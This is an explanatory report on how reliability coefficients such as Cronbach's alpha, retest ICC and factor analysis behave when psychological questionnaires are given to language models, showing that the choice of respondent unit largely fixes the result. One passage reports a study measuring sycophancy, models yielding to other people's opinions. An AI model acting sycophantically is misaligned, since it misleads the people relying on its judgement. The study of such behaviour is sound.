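# Choosing the respondent unit when computing reliability coefficients for language models

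## What a reliability coefficient needs from its respondents

A reliability coefficient is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that expresses how consistently a test separates the people who take it. Psychologists report these coefficients for questionnaires on topics such as anxiety, extraversion and political attitudes. Researchers have recently begun to give the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to report the same coefficients for their answers. The coefficients can be computed from any table of numbers, but the rows of the table are supposed to represent different people, and a language model does not come with a set of people to fill them.

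Suppose a paper reports that a model answered an extraversion scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 and calls this human-like, but doesn't say what the rows of its data table were. The figure is within the range of 0.70 to 0.90 that Lin (2027) gives as the common benchmark for established human instruments in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. But the rows might be 500 repetitions of the questionnaire by one model, 500 invented characters that the model was told to play, or 50 different models, and 0.85 would mean something different in each case. One statistical error Lin lists is counting 1,000 outputs of a single model as 1,000 independent participants. This report uses *respondent unit* to mean whatever fills one row, whether a person or something else.

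### The table and its coefficients

Here is a small invented table, with five respondents and three items on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Respondent | "I am talkative" | "I enjoy parties" | "I am quiet" (reverse-scored) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| R2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| R3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| R4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| R5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

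The third item is *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreement with it indicates less extraversion. The researcher therefore subtracts each answer to it from 6 before adding up the scores. R1 strongly disagreed with "I am quiet" and answered 1, which becomes a 5. Test writers include such items partly to catch respondents who agree with everything. According to Lin, some language models do this, and he cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

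Classical test theory, which underlies the coefficients, splits every observed score X into a true score T and an error E. Traub and Rowley (1991) introduce this split with a thought experiment in *Understanding Reliability*, a teaching module for educational testers. One student takes the same test 100 times, and no sitting affects the next. The scores have an average of 19.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The average estimates the student's true score, and the standard deviation is the *standard error of measurement*, the typical size of the error in one score.

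The word "true" is slightly misleading, because only the scatter in scores counts as error and a true score includes any constant bias. A student who scores too high every time because they are clever at taking tests has a high true score. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines a true score more formally as the expected value of the observed scores over replications of the measurement, so someone has to decide what a replication is. It cites *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (Lord and Novick, 1968) for the objection to the older, "platonic" reading, in which the true score is the real amount of the trait.

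With many respondents, the variance of the observed scores is the sum of the true-score variance and the average error variance. Reliability is the first part as a share of the whole:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Traub and Rowley give the example of an observed variance of 100. If 90 of that is true variance and 10 is error, the reliability is 0.90. If 40 is true variance and 60 is error, the reliability is 0.40. The distribution of scores from a single sitting looks the same in both cases. A researcher needs some kind of repeated measurement to tell them apart, and the familiar coefficients differ mainly in what they treat as the repetition.

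*Cronbach's alpha* treats the items as repetitions of one another. For a test of k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

In the table above, the three items have variances of 2.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which add up to 5.0, and the totals have a variance of 12.5. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 5.0/12.5) = 0.90. The variance of the totals exceeds 5.0 because the items rise and fall together from row to row. For example, respondents who call themselves talkative also tend to enjoy parties. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances and alpha would be zero. The factor k/(k − 1) scales alpha so that it equals 1 when every item ranks and spaces the respondents identically. With the same answers, forgetting to reverse-score "I am quiet" would reduce the variance of the totals to 2.5 and alpha to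 −1.5.

The name comes from Cronbach (1951), who showed in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* that alpha is the mean of the coefficients a researcher would get by splitting the test into halves in every possible way. Cronbach (1978) later wrote in *Citation Classics* that alpha describes the consistency "of persons, over items, holding occasion fixed", and recalled that he had once imagined five companion coefficients, one for each other arrangement of those three terms. All three matter for language models, but something has to stand in for the persons, and it is not obvious what an occasion would be.

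A high alpha is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kline (2020), in *Psychometrics*, warns that alpha depends on the number of items as well as their consistency. When items correlate at only 0.05 on average, a test of 76 items with equal variances still reaches an alpha of 0.80. A high value doesn't show that the items measure a single thing, because alpha assumes that they do.

To measure *test-retest reliability*, a researcher gives the same test to the same respondents twice and correlates the two sets of total scores. The correlation depends on whether respondents keep their relative positions, so their scores don't have to be identical. In Kline's example, five people score 10, 15, 25, 32 and 36 the first time and 15, 20, 30, 37 and 41 the second. Every score rises by 5, and the correlation is a perfect 1.0. For language models, the important case is a single respondent that gives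 exactly the same answers twice. It supplies only one pair of totals, and a correlation can't be computed from one pair.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of score variance that lies between respondents rather than between repeats of the same respondent. The simplest of its several versions counts any difference between a respondent's two scores as error, so the uniform five-point rise in Kline's example lowers it to about 0.90. Researchers who care about the scores themselves, not just the ranking, tend to prefer this kind of ICC.

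*Factor analysis* produces a structure rather than the single number the other methods give. It starts with the correlations between items, each computed down the rows of the table, and looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain them. Charles Spearman devised an early form in 1904, assuming that all mental tests drew on one general intelligence, and L. L. Thurstone later extended the method to several factors. With a personality inventory, researchers usually check whether items written for the same trait group together. An item that every respondent answers identically drops out of the analysis because it has no variance and so can't correlate with other items.

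### Why the coefficient belongs to a group of respondents

All four methods need rows that differ, and the size of the differences affects the result. In the small table, removing R1 and R5, the most and the least extraverted respondents, lowers alpha from 0.90 to 0.69. The questionnaire and the three remaining rows of answers are unchanged, but the respondents span a narrower range of extraversion.

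Traub and Rowley conclude that a test "by itself is neither reliable nor unreliable"; reliability is a property of the scores it produces in a particular group. They describe a teacher who gets better every year and uses the same examination throughout. As more students reach the top of the scale, their scores bunch together and the reliability coefficient falls. The measurement seems to get worse only because there are fewer differences to detect. If all examinees had the same true score, every remaining difference would be error and reliability would be zero.

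The standard error of measurement, by contrast, is relatively insensitive to the group of test takers, as Lee and Harris note. In the small table, its usual estimate, the standard deviation of the totals times the square root of (1 − alpha), is 1.12 points with all five respondents and 1.15 with the middle three. A coefficient can therefore fall substantially while the precision of an individual score hardly changes.

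Definitions of reliability have long included a population. Lewis (2018) begins his with a population of people and a test. The 1999 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, quoted in *Parallel universes and parallel measures* (2010), defines reliability as consistency over repeated testing of "a population of individuals or groups". Even so, researchers often talk as if the coefficient were a property of the questionnaire alone. Thompson and Vacha-Haase (2000), as reported by Kline, suspected that this belief encourages a "black box" mentality, in which everyone assumes a test is reliable because its developers once established that it was. An alpha from a test manual is not a safe guide to a new sample of people, and it is a worse guide to a sample of respondents that are not people.

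To choose the population, Lee and Harris start from the *object of measurement*, the thing whose differences the scores are supposed to capture. In a school examination, the objects are the students. The investigator then decides which conditions may vary from one replication to the next, and variation from those sources counts as error. They say the right choice depends on what the scores are for. Their example is an admissions test whose users want to know whether candidates would keep their ranking with other questions on another day. Alpha computed from one sitting doesn't count variation between days as error, so it will probably overstate the scores' reliability for this purpose. Lee and Harris add that investigators working with classical theory often pick a coefficient without seriously considering what may vary between replications, though in doing so they still make an assumption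 about it. Researchers who test people can usually rely on custom to make these choices tolerably well, but research on language models has no such custom.

### How a language model answers an item

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. For example, given the item "I am talkative" and an instruction to reply with a number from 1 to 5, a model might assign probabilities of 5, 10, 15, 50 and 20 per cent to the five numbers. The model produces only these probabilities at this step, and the software around it then selects an answer.

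The *temperature* setting controls how random the selection is. At temperature 1 the software draws from the unaltered probabilities, and the answer is 4 half the time. That share rises to about 77 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 34 per cent at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Lin notes that repeated runs then agree almost perfectly, but cautions that the most repeatable setting may be the least typical of ordinary use. The *seed* is the number that starts the random generator. With the same model, prompt, settings and computing environment, the same seed should give the same draws, and a new seed gives new ones. A model that writes out some reasoning before it answers draws many tokens on the way to the number, and chance can affect each one.

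The probabilities depend on the whole prompt, which consists of the instructions, the item, the answer options and any description of a character to play. Details that most people would overlook can change the answers a good deal. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and then reversed the order of the answer options. On the sexism questionnaire, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19 per cent of its answers. Changing the prompt's final colon to a question mark had much less effect, and most models kept at least three quarters of their answers.

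Researchers also choose whether to send the items separately or in one conversation. Jung and colleagues sent each item in a separate call, left every model at its default temperature, repeated the procedure with five seeds and extracted the chosen number from the text of each reply. In this design, one answer cannot influence another, and the answers share only the model, the instructions and the settings. If the model instead receives the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in the *context window*, the text that the model can use, and alter the probabilities of later ones. Lin describes this effect as a pressure towards coherence, which can make the answers consistent whether or not a trait underlies them. The effect can also wear off in long sessions, and the model may then contradict its earlier answers. In both designs, one complete pass through the questionnaire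 is a *run*, which yields one row of numbers that looks just like a person's.

### What can fill a row

Researchers have several candidates for the respondent unit:

- Repeated runs of one model with the same prompt and settings, so that the rows differ only by the random draws.
- A *parameter grid*, in which the runs of one model differ in temperature, seed and the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but not in the character the model plays.
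- *Persona prompts*, each of which tells the model which person or character to answer as, so that one model supplies as many rows as there are descriptions.
- Different models, each with one row, which may hold the average of several runs.
- One model as a single respondent, with no population around it and so no coefficient that requires one.

Jung and colleagues chose the last option when they assessed reliability. They counted how many of a model's answers stayed the same after each change of wording or order. They left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because, they argued, nobody yet knows how to construct a proper sample of language models. To assess validity, however, they compared across models, treating each model as a row of data, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the sexism and racism scores.

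## How the choice of respondents fixes the coefficient

Nobody can list everything that makes one person answer differently from another, but a researcher testing a language model builds each row of data and knows far more about what its answers have in common. The researcher can therefore roughly predict alpha before collecting any data, at least when the software sends each item in a separate call.

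### Where the covariance comes from

Alpha is positive only when items *covary*, or rise and fall together from row to row. Let X_i and X_j be the answers to two items. Let u stand for everything that all the answers in a row share and that can differ between rows, such as the temperature or the persona prompt. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, splits the covariance of the two items into two parts:

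Cov(X_i, X_j) = E[Cov(X_i, X_j | u)] + Cov(E[X_i | u], E[X_j | u])

Here E means "average" and the vertical bar means "for a given u". The part E[Cov(X_i, X_j | u)] is the covariance that remains among rows with the same u. With separate calls it is zero, because the software draws each answer independently and a high draw on one item tells us nothing about the draw on the next. This leaves

Cov(X_i, X_j) = Cov(E[X_i | u], E[X_j | u])

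In words, two items can covary only if a change in u shifts the average answer to both.

Suppose a researcher runs a ten-item questionnaire 500 times with one prompt and one temperature. Every row has the same u, so the averages don't shift, every covariance is zero, and alpha should be about zero. It will differ from zero by chance, but usually by no more than about 0.13.

The expected alpha does not depend on how repeatable the model's answers are. In the earlier example of a model answering "I am talkative", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the variance of the answers from 1.11 to 0.38, but the expected alpha is zero at both settings.

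If the answers never vary, as often happens at temperature 0, the item variances and the variance of the totals are both zero, so the formula contains 0/0 and alpha is undefined. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a condition in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a rating of 7, the top of the scale, on all four items in all 210 trials. Alpha is blank for that condition in the results table, even though no answers in the study were more consistent in the ordinary sense of the word.

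In the other condition, Claude had an alpha of 0.644, with a mean rating of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.06. If the ratings were whole numbers, at most about a dozen of the 210 trials can have included a rating other than 1, and those few trials determined the coefficient. The paper attributes the low alpha to near-zero variance rather than poor coherence between the items, which seems right.

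The derivation also shows that realistic answers to each item are not enough to produce a realistic alpha. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a paper on generating survey data, points out that alpha depends on linking answers that come from the same respondent. A model could reproduce the exact percentage of people who choose each option on every item and still have an alpha of zero if each simulated respondent's answers are unrelated to one another.

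### What the answers in a row can share

Varying only the temperature can also produce covariance, because temperature changes the average answer. In the "I am talkative" example, the average is 4.01 at temperature 0.2, 3.97 at 0.5 and 3.75 at 0.9. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) used these three temperatures in a parameter grid. If a scale had ten items with this same distribution, and a third of the rows used each temperature, alpha would be about 0.2, even though the rows would differ only in randomness and not in anything resembling extraversion.

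The wording of the prompt can have a larger effect, since a phrase that makes a model more cheerful or more cautious may change its answers to many items at once. *LMLPA* (2024), a personality test for language models, used 220 sets of answers from GPT-4 Turbo, each with a different system prompt, and all its alphas were above 0.8. This number of sets came from a rule of thumb for human samples, five respondents for each of 44 items. Adding more sets makes the estimate of alpha more precise but doesn't change the value being estimated, which depends on how much the prompts differ and which items' answers change with them.

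Persona prompts usually differ a great deal. If the model is told that it is a shy librarian in one row and a party organiser in another, its answers to every item about extraversion are likely to differ between the two. *Extraversion* was the most extreme scale in *The Personality Trap* (2026), which gave questionnaires to personas that language models had generated. Its alpha with GPT-4 was 1.00 to two decimal places.

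When each row is a different model, the answers in a row share whatever distinguishes that model from the others, including its training. Some of these differences lower alpha. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the Extraversion scale of a common personality inventory had an alpha of 0.167 across the 25 models, but 0.932 when the reverse-keyed items were left out. The paper attributes the low value to a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. A model with more of this tendency scores higher on the ordinary items and, after reverse-scoring, lower on the reverse-keyed ones. A shared influence therefore raises alpha only if it moves the scored items in the same direction.

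A reused seed may also make answers covary, though this is inferred from how sampling works, not measured. Suppose the software uses one seed for all ten calls in one row and a different seed for the next row. Each of the ten calls then starts with the same random number. If that number selects the token "4" on one item, it will tend to select "4" on every item with similar probabilities. The answers will covary even though the model, the prompt and the temperature never change, so in this design the seed is part of u. The effect should be weaker in models that reason before they answer, because their ten calls soon diverge. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, used a fresh seed for each call to keep the draws independent.

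The above assumes that each item is sent in a separate call. When the model receives the whole questionnaire in one conversation, a chance 5 on "I am talkative" may make a 5 on "I enjoy parties" more likely, in which case E[Cov(X_i, X_j | u)] is no longer zero. Runs with identical settings can then differ consistently across items and have a positive alpha.

Kocielnik and colleagues observed a similar effect between a questionnaire and a task that followed it. One of their tasks tested sycophancy, here the tendency to give way to other people's opinions. Across the runs of a parameter grid, the models' stated intentions correlated on average at 0.47 with their behaviour later in the same conversation. When the researchers put the questionnaire and the task in separate calls with the same temperature, seed and system prompt, the correlation fell to −0.07. In a test of honesty about confidence,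 it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so most of that correlation must have come from something the two calls still shared.

The effect of earlier answers also depends on the model and the order of the items. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing personality with the earlier questions left in the conversation, compared three orderings. The personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted substantially, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

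### A worked example

An invented example shows how much these influences could matter. Take a questionnaire of ten items, scored as the mean of the ten answers, and suppose that the answers have these variances:

- 0.40 of item noise, which is new for every item in every run.
- 0.02 of shared variance between runs, because the answers in one conversation drift up or down together.
- 0.10 of shared variance between models.
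- 0.60 of shared variance between the personas that one model plays.

*Shared variance* here means variance between rows that moves all the items of the scale together. If every pair of items has the same covariance c, and each of the k items has noise e, the formula for alpha reduces to

alpha = kc / (kc + e)

For runs in one conversation, c is 0.02, so alpha is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40) = 0.33. When each row is a model or persona with one run, the shared variance also includes that run's drift, so c is 0.12 for models and 0.62 for personas. The last column of the table gives the ICC a researcher would get by repeating the questionnaire with the same respondents and comparing their scale means.

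| What fills a row | Shared variance c | Item noise e | Alpha | Retest ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model, separate calls | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs of one model, each in one conversation | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Models, one run each | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Models, averaged over 30 runs | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Personas within one model | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
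| Personas with half the standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The questionnaire and the precision of a single conversation are the same in every row of the table. If the same model answered repeatedly with the same prompt, its scale mean would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Yet alpha is 0.33 when the respondents are runs and 0.94 when they are personas. A researcher could therefore raise alpha without improving any items, by choosing respondents that differ more from one another.

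Kocielnik and colleagues come close to testing this directly, because they gave the same personality inventory to the same 11 models using both a parameter grid and persona prompts. The mean alpha for Extraversion was 0.24 with the grid and 0.86 with the personas. For the other four traits, it was between 0.61 and 0.72 with the grid and between 0.79 and 0.83 with the personas. Openness scores had about twice the standard deviation with personas, which would raise alpha. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the persona runs all used a temperature of 0.2 while the grid went up to 0.9. The persona answers therefore probably had less item noise, which would also raise alpha.

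The mean of 0.24 is also low largely because of one model, GPT-4o Mini, whose answers hardly varied across the grid. Without it, the mean is 0.63 according to the paper's table and 0.50 according to its text. The text describes GPT-4o Mini's alpha as roughly zero, but a zero could not have lowered the average of 11 models that much. Its alpha for Extraversion must have been about −3.7 if the table is right and about −2.4 if the text is. Alpha has no lower limit, and it can become very negative when items vary only slightly and in opposite directions, because the variance of the totals is then close to zero and the formula divides by it. The median across the 11 models, 0.70, summarizes the grid results better.

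Alpha falls when personas are more alike. In the invented example, halving their standard deviation cuts the variance between personas from 0.60 to 0.15 and alpha from 0.94 to 0.81. The effect also appears in real data. *The Personality Trap* compared ordinary sets of personas with sets labelled MaxN, which, judging by the label, were meant to be as neurotic as possible. For Llama 3.1 70B, the alpha for Neuroticism was 0.91 in the ordinary set and 0.27 in the MaxN set. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.92 in the ordinary set, and the MaxN entry is a dash, probably because the scores no longer varied.

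Alpha depends only on the ratio of c to e. It is the same when c is 0.06 and e is 0.04 as when c is 0.60 and e is 0.40, although the answers in the first case have a tenth of the variance. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulated people's attitudes to retirement, therefore recommends looking at the item variances alongside alpha. If a simulated population has a high alpha and much smaller item variances than real people, its members are stereotypes whose answers move "in lockstep". The paper also suggests that large item variances can make up for moderate correlations and raise alpha. This is wrong if all the variances grow by the same factor, because the factor cancels.

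### What averaging over runs does

If a researcher runs each model m times and averages its answers item by item, the noise falls to e/m and the drift of individual runs to 0.02/m, while the variance between models stays at 0.10. In the example, alpha for models is 0.75 with one run each, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with 30. With enough runs, alpha approaches 1, however noisy a single run is.

Averaging is fine if the aim is to rank models by their typical answers, because the average of 30 runs is a more precise score than one run. But the 0.99 describes the averages, and someone who later gives a model the questionnaire once should expect a much less precise score. An alpha for different models therefore means little without the number of runs averaged in each row.

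Treating every run as a separate row turns 20 models with 30 runs each into a table of 600 rows. Alpha stays near 0.75 because each row still contains one run, but the sample looks much larger than it is, since only 20 models supply the variance between models. Researchers have made the same mistake with people. *We need more replication research*, an article on test-retest reliability, describes studies in which ten participants each answered a questionnaire four times and the analysis treated the results as 40 independent respondents.

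Averaging over items also reduces noise, as data from 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) illustrate. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two sets of individual answers correlated at 0.550. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire, and the two sets of model averages over those items correlated at 0.915.

### Why alpha and a retest can disagree

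Alpha is higher than the retest ICC in most rows of the table, and the difference comes from drift within a conversation. For models with one run each, the variance of the scale mean is 0.10 between models, plus 0.02 from the drift of the run, plus 0.40/10 = 0.04 from item noise, for a total of 0.16.

Alpha uses a single run, in which the drift moves all ten items together and so cannot be distinguished from a lasting difference between models. Alpha therefore treats both as true variance and equals 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. In a retest, each model has a new run with a new drift, so the drift contributes to the difference between two scores from the same model. The ICC therefore treats the drift variance of 0.02 as error and equals 0.10/0.16 = 0.625. If the researcher had sent the items in separate calls, there would be no drift, and both coefficients would be 0.71.

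When the rows are runs of a single model, only drift and noise distinguish them, and alpha is 0.33. But a researcher can't give the questionnaire to the same run again in a new conversation, and if each run is paired with another run of the same model, the expected ICC is zero. This alpha shows that answers within a conversation are correlated, which could be useful to know, but it doesn't measure whether the model would score the same tomorrow.

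Psychologists call the same problem in people *transient error*. For example, someone in a bad mood may answer every item more gloomily for an afternoon. Ilies and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond alpha*, found transient error in measures of ability, personality and emotion, with the largest amounts in emotion, and concluded that the almost universal use of alpha leads researchers to overestimate reliability. Whether the mood counts as error depends on what researchers want to measure. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, a study of smokers' moods, therefore uses two coefficients. Its *reliability* includes temporary states in the true variance, and its *consistency* is the share of that true variance that belongs to the lasting trait. In the invented example, with one run per model, reliability would be 0.12/0.16 = 0.75 and consistency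 0.10/0.12 = 0.83, and their product is the ICC of 0.625.

*Part II*, an article on the use and misuse of Cronbach's alpha, calls it a misconception that each test has only one reliability, so neither alpha nor the ICC is the single correct one. For language models, a paper needs to specify what each row of the data represents and what would count as a repetition of it.

The spread of the rows affects a retest ICC as much as it affects alpha. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave each of 31 models the same panel of 30 synthetic respondents and repeated the survey 20 times. The ICCs ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. The paper presents them as a measure of how reproducible a single synthetic respondent is, but they also depend on how differently a model portrays the 30 respondents. A model that answers similarly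 for all of them will have a low ICC even if its answers change little between repeats.

### Differences that belong to single items

The example assumes that all item noise is drawn anew in each run, so that it shrinks as the number of runs grows. This simplification matters for the averages because a model may also have a lasting tendency on a particular item, which more runs will not average away. For example, a model trained to deny having feelings may always disagree with "I often feel blue", however it answers the rest of the scale. Personas can have such tendencies too.

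If half of the 0.40 consists of lasting differences of this kind between models, alpha with one run each is still 0.75, because a lasting habit can't be distinguished from a chance answer in a single run. With 30 runs alpha is 0.83 instead of 0.99, and more runs won't raise it further. The retest ICC for single runs rises from 0.625 to 0.75, since the habits return at every repeat and help to tell the models apart. Alpha therefore counts a lasting habit with one item as error while the retest ICC counts it as signal, and the two coefficients also treat the drift of a run in opposite ways.

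Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that estimates several sources of variance at once, has separate terms for the two effects. *Beyond classical metrics*, which applies the theory to physiological measurements, uses person-by-item variance for a person's lasting peculiarities with certain items and person-by-occasion variance for a person's temporary shifts. A study that ran several models on all the items several times could estimate the same quantities with models in place of persons.

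The data on 50 models give some evidence that the simplification matters. If a single item has a retest correlation of 0.55 and the rest is fresh noise, the average of 35 such items should have a correlation of about 0.98, but the observed correlation was 0.915. Stable habits on individual items would produce such a gap, as would shifts that affect a whole run. The comparison is rough because the 0.55 comes from only three items, none of which were among the 35.

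### What the factors describe

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between items, so the derivation applies to it too. With separate calls, every correlation comes from u, and the factors can only describe how u affects the items. The same questionnaire could therefore produce completely different factors depending on how the rows differ. If they differ in temperature, items will group together when their answers shift in similar ways as randomness increases. If they differ in persona, the factors will show which characteristics the model portrays together. If the rows are different models, the factors will show how those models differ.

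In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each run as a respondent. They put two personality questionnaires into a single prompt and collected about 400 responses from each of three GPT models, drawing the temperature for each response at random between 0 and 1. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, has ten items for each of six traits. In a sample of 365 people, its items grouped largely as the theory predicts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits, which suggests that the runs differed mainly in how they handled such items. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically every time, so they could not factor-analyze its responses.

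Peereboom and colleagues suspected that the random temperatures might be responsible, so they collected another 401 responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. Those responses showed no sensible structure either. The researchers concluded that human questionnaires do not validly measure the same traits in these models, and that the traits may not exist in them.

The first conclusion is reasonable for differences between runs, but the second goes beyond what this design can test. At a fixed temperature, every row came from the same model and prompt, so rows could differ only through chance and its effects on later answers. Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a model is like a population from which one can draw people, and they acknowledge that if it is more like an individual, the analysis cannot recover the structure of its traits. If a very extraverted person answered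 the HEXACO-60 on 401 occasions and remembered none of them, their extraversion would be the same in every row, so it could not produce a factor.

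## Repeated samples from one model as respondents

Using runs as respondents makes sense if a language model is more like a population than a person. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) described this choice early on. GPT-4 might be one individual whose answers vary a little, or its probabilities for a given prompt might be a population, with each answer being one individual drawn from it. Researchers had used both interpretations without agreeing on one. Peereboom and colleagues call this the "measurement unit problem", and it matters to them because nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual.

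### The case for a population

One argument for treating repeated samples as respondents is that a model trained to predict text by many people learns probabilities that approximate the range of things those people would write, so each sample can be seen as a draw from that range. Another is that the differences between samples come from the model, whereas the differences between persona-prompted respondents come largely from descriptions that someone supplied.

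Suppose half the writers in the training data would answer 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I enjoy parties", and the other half would answer 1 to both. An ideal model asked the first question would give each answer a probability of one half. If it answers 5 and is then asked the second question in the same conversation, it should answer 5 again, because only the talkative writers give 5 as their first answer. Each run would then look like one person's answers, and 400 runs would have the same covariances as 400 people.

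The argument holds only if the whole questionnaire is in one conversation, since separate calls would draw a new writer for each item. The temperature must also be 1, because lower settings exaggerate the most common answers and underrepresent the less common writers. The argument applies less well to chat models than to models trained only to predict text. Developers train chat models further to respond as a helpful assistant, which probably reduces the population to variations on one character. Changing the seed doesn't help, because a new seed gives a different draw from the same probabilities.

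### What temperature draws produced

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to get more variety by giving each simulated participant its own temperature. In *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, they used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to repeat three experiments on how people interpret pronouns. Each participant was a run with a random temperature between 0.2 and 1.0, in which the model could see its earlier answers. In the first experiment, the model's responses had a variance of 0.024, compared with 0.055 for people. In the second, the variance was 0.043 for the model and 0.034 for people, and the difference was not significant.

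Temperature draws can sometimes produce about as much variance as people do, but the rows still differ only in randomness. As the temperature rises, the average rating for an item that the model nearly always rates 5 will fall towards the middle of the scale, while the average for one it usually rates 3 will hardly move. If a model describes itself as both very honest and very organized, items about honesty and organization may load on the same factor simply because their averages fall together. Lin calls the variation that temperature adds "measurement irrelevant".

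Peereboom and colleagues, whose factor analysis of the HEXACO-60 was discussed earlier, also drew temperatures at random. They first tried a *confirmatory* factor analysis, which tests whether a structure specified in advance can reproduce the correlations between items. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced correlations between factors larger than 1, which is impossible. For GPT-4, the calculation did not converge.

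Their other questionnaire was the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has four subscales and 42 items, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt". The scale appeared in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so those two models can't have memorized it. GPT-4 Turbo again gave constant answers to some items. The other two models' answers scored too low on the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin (KMO) index, a standard check of whether items share enough variance for factor analysis, and Peereboom and colleagues inferred that no underlying factor existed.

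The means and standard deviations they published suggest something different. The table gives four of the ten scales, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Respondents | Honesty-Humility (1–5) | Extraversion (1–5) | Successful Psychopathy (1–6) | Sadistic Cruelty (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 people | 3.58 (0.65) | 3.01 (0.71) | 1.92 (0.81) | 1.15 (0.36) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.60 (0.35) | 3.85 (0.41) | 1.68 (1.66) | 1.68 (1.66) |
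| GPT-4 | 4.63 (0.34) | 4.23 (0.29) | 1.02 (0.18) | 1.01 (0.18) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.46 (0.14) | 3.51 (0.12) | 1.01 (0.02) | 1.00 (0) |

Scores between 1 and 6 with a mean of 1.68 can have a standard deviation of at most 1.71. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 1.66 for both dark scales in the table and almost the same for the other two. Nearly every run must therefore have scored near the top or bottom of the scale. About six runs in seven answered "not at all like me" to almost everything, and about one in seven answered "very much like me".

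Alpha for these scales must have been at least 0.98, because the means also limit how large the item variances can be. Earlier research in people had found alphas of 0.87 to 0.95. The items thus had a lot in common, which may be why the KMO index failed. It relies on partial correlations, which become unstable when items nearly duplicate one another, and the paper reports such near-duplication in both models. The published figures don't explain why one run in seven gave answers at the other end of the scale. The model may have confused the answer codes, since a single prompt used H1 to H5 for one questionnaire and D1 to D6 for the other.

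A single run could explain GPT-4's whole result for Sadistic Cruelty. If 386 runs scored 1 and one scored about 4.5, the mean would be 1.01 and the standard deviation 0.18, the values in the table. The scale's correlation with Honesty-Humility was −0.22, not significantly different from the −0.33 in people, but that one run would be enough to produce this correlation if it also scored about 1.5 points below average on Honesty-Humility.

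### What the failed factor analyses can show

Defenders of this design can reply that a failed factor analysis is informative, since runs drawn from something like the human population should reproduce the human structure, and these runs did not. The reply has some force, because the runs that Peereboom and colleagues collected at a fixed temperature of 1.0 come close to what the population argument requires. Even in the human data, the confirmatory model had only mediocre fit and the exploratory analysis suggested seven factors instead of six, but most items grouped sensibly, unlike the models' items.

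This is good evidence that runs of these three chat models, released in 2023 and early 2024, did not behave like a sample of people. It is much weaker evidence about whether each model has stable traits, because such traits would be the same in every run.

Peereboom and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that even if a model is an individual, its scores for dark traits and Honesty-Humility should correlate negatively, as theory predicts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlations were about +0.4. However, the theory is about differences between people. More honest people tend to have fewer dark traits, but it doesn't follow that one person's chance fluctuations on the two scales will go in opposite directions. The positive correlations could also come from the one run in seven at the far end of the dark scales. They suggest that future work compare the variance between responses with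 the variance within them, which is a better way to investigate the question.

Constant answers seem to be less of a problem in some later data. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, with 30 runs per item, every item had some variance within every model. But a factor analysis of runs also requires the items to vary together.

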